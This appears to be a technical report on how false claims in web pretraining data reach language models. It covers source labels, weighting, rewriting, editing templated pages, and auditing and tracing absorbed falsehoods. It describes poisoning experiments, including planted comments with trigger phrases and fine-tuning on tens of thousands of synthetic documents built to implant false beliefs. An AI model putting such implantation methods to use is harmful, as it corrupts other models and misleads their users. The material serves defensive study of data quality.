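The final stage without labels was essential. A model that had labels throughout training scored only 50.3% when tested without them, well below the ordinary model. This matters because people rarely put a web address in front of their questions.

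It would make sense for a builder to use only checked or trusted pages in the unlabelled stage, because false pages there would reach the model without any sign of their source, and the model would have less time to forget them. Gao and colleagues did not test this restriction.

Adding a label to a question can also change the answer. On a test of common-sense questions, the model trained on labelled pages scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan. The model had evidently learned that answers differ from site to site.

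But it isn't clear that the model learned to rely on some sites more than others during training. Replacing each domain name with a random string gave the same average score, so the benefit came from marking which documents shared a source, not from the names themselves, such as Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may just organise the text better without distinguishing good sources from bad. They ran each experiment once and did not study what happens after fine-tuning. The labelled model scored 3.3 points higher on TruthfulQA, but with at most 817 questions, the difference could be due to chance.

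The result with random strings suggests that a builder could label pages by near-duplicate cluster instead of by domain. All pages from one template would then share a label, even if they were spread over a thousand domains. No one appears to have tried this.

Labels may also make a model worse at answering short questions, such as one about someone's net worth. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports experiments on artificial languages in which models had to infer hidden properties of a text. Models trained with labels were worse at this when the prompt was short, but caught up when it was longer.

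### Can a model learn which labels to trust?

The most direct evidence comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

1. The model trained on statements that an alias such as "xyz" meant a particular person, such as Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random strings. Statements with the first string always agreed with the answers, and statements with the second never did.
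2. The model trained on statements about new aliases, with the same two strings but no questions or answers.

The researchers then asked the model questions about the new aliases. It answered better when the statement had carried the reliable string, although nothing in the second stage showed which statements were right. It had learned in the first stage how much to rely on each source. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters.

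This is encouraging for labels, but several of the details are less so:

- The first stage contained plenty of evidence about which source was wrong. No other page may contradict Marlowe's false fortune, so a model would have no reason to distrust the site.
- When the strings were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the string than on whether a statement agreed with the answers. It learned more from wrong statements with the reliable string than from right ones with the unreliable string. A site with accurate birthdays and a few invented fortunes could benefit from the same misplaced trust.
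- In one test, the model learned best from statements with a string that it had never encountered before. The researchers couldn't explain this, and it suggests that a model won't necessarily be cautious about a new domain.
- The effect weakened as the model processed more examples between updates. Pretraining uses large batches, so the effect could be weaker there.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy datasets and warn that widespread conspiracy theories could look reliable to a model because they support one another.

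A written warning does not replace a label. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that fine-tuning a model on documents that flag a claim as false makes it treat the claim as true. Adding "this figure is unverified" to every templated page may achieve little, and would also repeat the same wording thousands of times.

### Giving trusted sources more weight

A builder can decide in advance which sites are reliable and repeat their pages in the training data, rather than depend on training to teach the model which sources are reliable. Olmo 3's developers based such repetition on quality scores. A builder could instead base it on a site's estimated accuracy, as in Knowledge-Based Trust, or on links, as in TrustRank.

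In the simple model above, repeating the correct page $w$ times has the same effect as dividing $k_f/k_t$ by $w$. With nine false pages for every true one, showing the true page four times raises the correct answer's share from 10% to 31%, and showing it nine times raises it to 50%. Further repetition is of limited use, since research that Mohri and colleagues cite found diminishing returns after about four passes over the same text. Weighting also can't correct Marlowe's net worth if no trusted site gives it.

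A builder can't solve this by using trusted sources alone, because they are too small and too narrow. Longpre and colleagues trained models on the Pile with one source removed at a time:

| Source removed | Share of the text | Change in average question-answering result |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% |
| Biomedical papers from PubMed | 15% | −1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3% |

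Each row comes from a single model, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But removing Common Crawl, the least trustworthy of these sources, did the most harm. Its pages cover many subjects that the other sources don't. Removing it even hurt answers to academic questions more than removing the academic papers did.

Lowering the weight of particular kinds of page is safer. Graf and colleagues suggest doing this for pages that allow comments without an account. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls and flagging those with new comments. For templated pages, a builder could lower the weight of large clusters from unchecked sites. The false claims would remain in the data, but the model would train on them less often and have more time to forget them between exposures.

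### What rewriting does

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training, to get more use out of a limited supply of text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this. The developer gives the rewriting model a page and an instruction, such as to turn the page into a tutorial, a table, a maths problem or a list of frequently asked questions. The developer then trains a new model on a mixture of rewritten and original text.

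Rewriting is cheap because a model with about a billion parameters worked as well as one with 27 billion in most cases. Producing 486 billion tokens took about 14,700 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $29,000 at $2 per hour, far less than checking the claims would.

Rewriting also rescued text that filters would normally reject. The team used FineWeb-Edu's classifier to pick pages with high scores (4 or 5) and low scores (0 or 1), then averaged the results of 12 tests:

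| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Low-scoring pages | 8.83 |
| High-scoring pages | 11.82 |
| Half low-scoring pages rewritten as tutorials, half high-scoring pages | 12.99 |
| Half high-scoring pages rewritten as tutorials, half high-scoring pages | 14.30 |

Marlowe's page would probably score low, so a quality filter would remove its false claim by accident, and rewriting the page would bring the claim back. The benchmark scores don't measure whether rewritten claims are true, so they don't show whether this happened.

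Rewriting can create new templates. Of 10,000 texts by one version of Alibaba's Qwen 3, 7,619 began with "Problem:". A model trained on more varied text from SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, scored higher than the one trained on Qwen 3's text, although many of SmolLM2's maths problems lacked a complete solution.

### How many false claims survive a rewrite

Graf and colleagues tested rewriting on pages with planted comments that had already passed their filters. They split each page into paragraphs of up to 225 words and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each one in high-quality English like Wikipedia's. Then they checked whether the planted content was still there:

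| Planted content | Pages | Share that still contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |
| Random characters after a trigger phrase | 257 | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word | 310 | 1.0% |

Rewriting removed almost everything that looked strange but kept about two thirds of the claims, give or take about five points. The loss of the other third doesn't show that the rewriting model recognises doubtful claims. It may have dropped true claims just as often, but Graf and colleagues didn't plant any for comparison. The planted text was also a comment on a page about something else, whereas a net worth is the main point of Marlowe's page, so a rewriting model would probably keep it more often.

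A rewrite can therefore turn a clumsy false page into a fluent page that is still false. A rewriting model would probably drop the template code from the live page's heading and keep the sentence about the fortune. The new version could pass filters that the original failed, as some of Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's restyled pages did.

Rewriting can also prevent near-duplicate software from detecting pages that share a template, just as a publisher's own rewording can. It may make false claims easier to learn, because turning each page into a tutorial, a table and a list of questions produces three copies of any false claim. A builder should therefore look for templates and check their claims before rewriting anything, and keep the address and cluster label of each original page.

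### Editing a single slot

Templated pages allow a more precise kind of rewriting. Once an auditor knows that a publisher's pages give accurate birthdays but invented net worths, a short script can delete the net-worth sentence from every page that uses the template. This requires one decision per template, keeps the accurate birthdays, and avoids the errors a language model might add if it rewrote the pages.

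The script could also replace the amount with a statement that the net worth is unknown, but deleting the whole sentence is safer. Although a similar change helped in Gekhman and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, nobody has shown that it works in pretraining. The statement would also be false for people whose net worth is public, like the politician Tobias Renn.

### Which option suits which page

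These choices assume that the auditor has checked a sample from each template, slot by slot.

| Kind of page | What to do | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate templated pages, such as timetables | Keep them, but limit the number per template if they make up much of the corpus | Facts about obscure things, which take up some of the model's capacity |
| Random words or broken templates without usable facts | Remove them | Almost nothing |
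| One false slot among accurate ones, as on Marlowe's page | Delete the sentence with the false slot from the whole family | The accurate facts, and the same false claim on other publishers' pages |
| False fixed text, such as praise for every hospital | Delete the fixed sentence and check the slots separately | Any errors in the slots |
| Mostly false slots | Remove the whole family, from every crawl | Reworded copies that the software did not group |
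| Claims that nobody can confirm or refute | Label the pages by template, give them a low weight, and leave them out of the final unlabelled stage | Some false claims, which the model encounters less often |
| Accurate but badly written pages | Rewrite them and compare a sample with the originals | Errors that the rewriting model adds |
| Pages nobody has checked | Label them with their source, and don't rewrite them yet | An unknown number of false claims, which an auditor can still trace |

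## Testing a trained model for absorbed falsehoods

Some false pages will stay in a corpus whatever its builder does, so an auditor also needs to find out what the trained model learned from them. A single wrong answer doesn't show where a falsehood came from, so a fuller test has five steps:

1. Choose false claims that a search has found in the corpus, and record how many pages make each one.
2. Train a matched control, which is a model trained identically except that true statements replace the false ones.
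3. Ask both models about each claim, directly and indirectly.
4. Give both models tasks whose results depend on the claim.
5. Train the model on correct statements and repeat the tests.

Most auditors can't afford to pretrain a large model twice, so researchers usually continue training an existing model on two versions of a small corpus.

### Why the control matters

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on text that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body. Its score on MMLU fell by 8.0 points. A control trained on correct anatomy lost only 0.2 points less, so the extra training caused nearly all of the loss.

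MMLU would also not have revealed the falsehood itself. Only six of its 14,042 questions mention the spleen, and two of those are about its location. The model trained on the falsehood answered both correctly, but it preferred the false answer on all 12 of the researchers' own location questions.

Two models trained on true text also disagree with each other by chance. To allow for this, Tian and Rizoiu trained a second control, $B$, with a different random seed. If $A$ is the first control, $P$ is the falsely trained model, and $T(X,Y)$ is the share of cases in which $X$ is right and $Y$ gives the planted answer, the excess due to false training is

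$$T_{\text{excess}} = T(A,P) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[T(A,B) + T(B,A)\right].$$

### From an answer to a decision

The main experiment tested whether a model that repeats a false fact also acts on it. Eight models trained on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per fact, while their controls trained on the true capitals. In the direct probe, a model failed if it gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one.

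The researchers then used the models' answers to play a game. The model doesn't see the board, which shows eight city cards, including Paris and Berlin. A program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. For any two cards, four of the seven questions name one city but not the other, so one wrong answer can't change the result. The program can pick Berlin over Paris only if at least three of the four answers that separate them fit Berlin, or if two do and a tie-break goes to Berlin.

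| Model | False capital preferred in direct probe | False card chosen: control | False card chosen: false training | Correct card chosen: control | Correct card chosen: false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
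| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

The models chose the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct probes, but false choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The proportion of false statements in the training data was also extreme, at about 35% of tokens for the two smallest models, although the corpus kept 465 true statements per country.

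Some of this gap comes from the form of the question. The smallest model chose the false capital every time when comparing two cities, and 94.5% of the time when choosing among eight. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, it chose the false one only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for the controls. The model may be bad at such questions, since its control won only 56.5% of games. That can't explain the result for Qwen3.5-9B, which played almost perfectly. The false sentences may have changed how that model completes a sentence without replacing what it had already learned about capitals.

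Training on false claims also caused errors with no obvious connection to the planted answer. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, while its choices of the false card rose by only 10.3 points. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the program can choose a third city, so an auditor should count all errors.

Passing the direct probe did not guarantee a correct decision either. With 500 false statements per fact, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still passed in 15 of 33 cases, meaning that it preferred the true capital. Those cases produced 12 of the 18 games in which it chose the false card and its control chose the right one. Two controls differed in this way in 1.5 games on average. In the smallest model, the preference for the true capital fell from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale in the cases that passed. An auditor should therefore record which answer the model prefers and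 how strongly.

Asking a model for an intermediate step can reveal an absorbed falsehood that doesn't appear in a short answer. One model trained on false claims correctly gave Chile's currency as the peso when asked only for the currency. When asked to name the capital first, it said Berlin and then gave the currency as the euro. Across 231 such questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on false claims gave an answer based on the false capital 63 times when they named the capital first, and once when they didn't.

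### A story that outlasted its number

Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom they had charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson.

The researchers trained a small model on 100 passages from such posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text, repeating each training run three times. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B according to the appendix, but Qwen3.5 according to the main text. They gave each trained model 12 prompts, such as a request for a news briefing. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, 3 of 36 after the corrected versions, and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Ten of the 12 prompts didn't mention arson, and these produced 13 of the 15 false claims.

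Only seven of the 15 gave the number as 183, so an auditor who searched for that number would have missed more than half. To separate the number from the story, the researchers wrote new passages that varied each one independently:

| Training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 arrests for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
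| 183 people charged | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 arrests for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The model learned the story from the wording, whether or not the number was right. A model could likewise learn a story from the fixed text of a templated page while forgetting what was in the slots.

A model can also repeat a false number less often without making better decisions. The researchers asked models how many people police had charged, then applied a fixed rule that tested whether the reply exceeded 50 or 100. Models trained on false posts answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies at an early checkpoint and in 3 of 48 at a late one. Wrong decisions still rose from 78 to 86 of 96, because many replies changed to 133, which also exceeds both thresholds. The false posts did not cause all of these errors, since models trained on neutral text made 68 wrong decisions and those trained on corrected posts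 made 48. The test covered one false story and one small model, and the three training runs on false posts varied from 2 to 8 false assertions in 12 answers.

### Challenging the model

A model may also give up a false claim as soon as someone questions it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with 24 false claims, including one that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 machine-written documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

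They tested the claims indirectly, for example by asking for a smart oven's code or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the models in three ways:

- They told the model that it had just trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles.
- They asked it to find the errors in a text that made the claim.
- They had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

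When challenged, the models stuck to most of the plausible claims and often supported them with details from the documents. They were less consistent about claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Giving a reasoning model more time to think made little difference.

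These claims affected behaviour much more than the false capitals did in the game, perhaps partly because the documents were more varied. When Slocum and colleagues used fewer kinds of document but kept the total at 40,000, direct answers hardly changed, while the effect on indirect questions weakened considerably. Tian and Rizoiu's smaller models had learned the false capitals from only five sentence templates. Pages from a single template may therefore teach a model to repeat a claim more than to use it, and a builder who rewrites those pages in many formats could make the problem worse.

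Slocum and colleagues also found that adding or removing reputable names and institutions in the documents made little difference, so a false page may not need to look authoritative for a model to absorb its claims.

### What correction restored

Tian and Rizoiu tried to correct the false capitals by training on true statements. In one experiment, false statements had replaced all the true ones in the training data of Qwen2.5-1.5B. After correction, the model preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons but won only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than chance. A control model given the same correction won 88.4%.

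Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restored the fact but not the decisions built on it. However, the falsely trained models had won 81% to 94% of games before the correction, so the correction seems to have damaged decision-making that still worked. After it, the models chose the false capital in only 25 of 825 games. Their answers had become almost random, as they said yes to 50.1% of questions where yes was right and 49.0% where it was wrong.

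This result comes from three runs of one model. The researchers started with nine combinations of model and type of fact, but six failed an initial test of competence at the game, and in two others correction also damaged some or all of the controls.

When the false statements appeared alongside true ones, correction worked better. The models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons and won 82.7% of games, down from 88.8%, with no consistent difference from the controls. When told to use the false capital, they did so in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 for corrected controls, so some trace of the falsehood remained. Well-known facts on the web are more like this experiment, while Marlowe's fortune, which may have no accurate page, is more like the first.

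After further training that merely left out the affected countries, the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. This training lasted only about two million tokens, so the result doesn't rule out forgetting over a much longer period.

Another option is to supply correct information in the prompt, which changes the answer but not the model. When the researchers explained the legal categories to the models trained on false bushfire posts, none of 12 answers asserted arson arrests.

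### Tracing an answer to training text

If the corpus is open, an auditor can search it for the source of a false answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the OLMo models, searching 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds:

1. It finds the longest passages of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, using a suffix array.
2. It keeps the most distinctive passages, which are usually long or contain rare words.
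3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by the words they share with the question and answer.

Templated pages are hard to trace with this method because a passage such as "has a net worth of $4 million" may match thousands of pages about other people, and the ten retrieved documents may not include the one about Marlowe. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem in code, where renaming items breaks up the matching text and the true source no longer ranks first.

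An index of people and things avoids some of this. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled every mention they could find of more than seven million entities in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team". At least 97% of the passages they retrieved with the index were correct, even as they retrieved more per entity, while the precision of two text searches fell to 84% and 27%. The index also records the training step at which a model saw each passage, so an auditor can compare versions of the model from before and after that step.

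Gottesman and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters on this corpus of 3.6 billion tokens. Labelling it took eight GPUs five days. At the same rate, labelling OLMoTrace's 4.6 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 million GPU-hours and cost roughly $2.5 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Obscure people like Marlowe would also need entries in the database used to identify entities.

### Why a match doesn't prove the cause

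Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a document that matches a model's answer did not necessarily cause it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much individual passages affect a model's answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for one more step on a passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Wikipedia sentences that stated the fact raised it by 0.52 points on average. Sentences chosen by TrackStar, a method that compares how different texts would change the model's parameters, raised it by 0.90 points, although they stated the fact less often.

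The researchers also traced 1,592 wrong answers to passages in C4. Only 7.1% of the top-ranked passages stated the model's answer, and many of those answers were valid alternatives. More often, a passage matched only part of the question or answer. When the model wrongly answered "English", one top-ranked passage was a website notice, repeated many times, that an entry was available only in English and other languages. So an auditor may find no page with the false claim even when the training data caused the error.

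Tracing a model's false claim back to its training documents is even harder when many documents repeat the claim. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented facts and tested whether tracing methods found the documents containing them. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that one leading method found fell from about 90% to below 10%.

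One reason is that these methods use the gradient of the loss, which shows how a text would change the model's parameters. If the model already gives a token probability $p$, then

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = (1-p)\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{odds}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{odds}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When a token has probability $p = 0.99$, the factor $1-p$ reduces the signal to 1% of the alternative gradient, even if that token states the fact. Using the alternative gradient and counting only the most influential tokens in each document raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

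The most direct way to test whether the suspected pages caused a false answer is to remove them, retrain the model and repeat the question. Yu and colleagues did this with a separate set of real facts, and removing the documents that their best method ranked highest reduced accuracy by 46%.

### When the corpus is closed

Outsiders can test a model whose training data are secret by asking it direct, indirect and challenging questions. They should turn off web search first, because otherwise a chatbot may be repeating a page it has just read. Claims that a model gets from its prompt also tend to hold up less well under repeated objections than claims learned from documents, according to *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026).

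Outsiders can also repeat DFRLab's test of whether a model continues a known text word for word, but the test would miss a claim the model learned without memorising the wording.

An auditor could test for such claims by swapping values between pages made from the same template. Suppose archived pages give invented fortunes for 200 people. For each person, the auditor asks the model to choose between the amount on their page and an amount from someone else's. A model with no information would choose the published amount about 100 times, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 114. A result of 130 would be good evidence that the amounts were in the training data, but it would not identify the publisher, since others may have used the same list. The test works only if the amounts are arbitrary, because if they were calculated from each person's fame, a model could guess them without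 having seen the pages.

If the model's weights are public, an outsider can also continue training it on true and false versions of the pages. This shows how such pages can affect the model, but not how its original training data affected it.

Searching an open corpus instead of the secret one has a similar limit. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the Olmo corpus as a substitute, on the grounds that web crawls probably make up most of both. Such a search can identify the kind of text that may have influenced a model, but not whether the model trained on any particular page.
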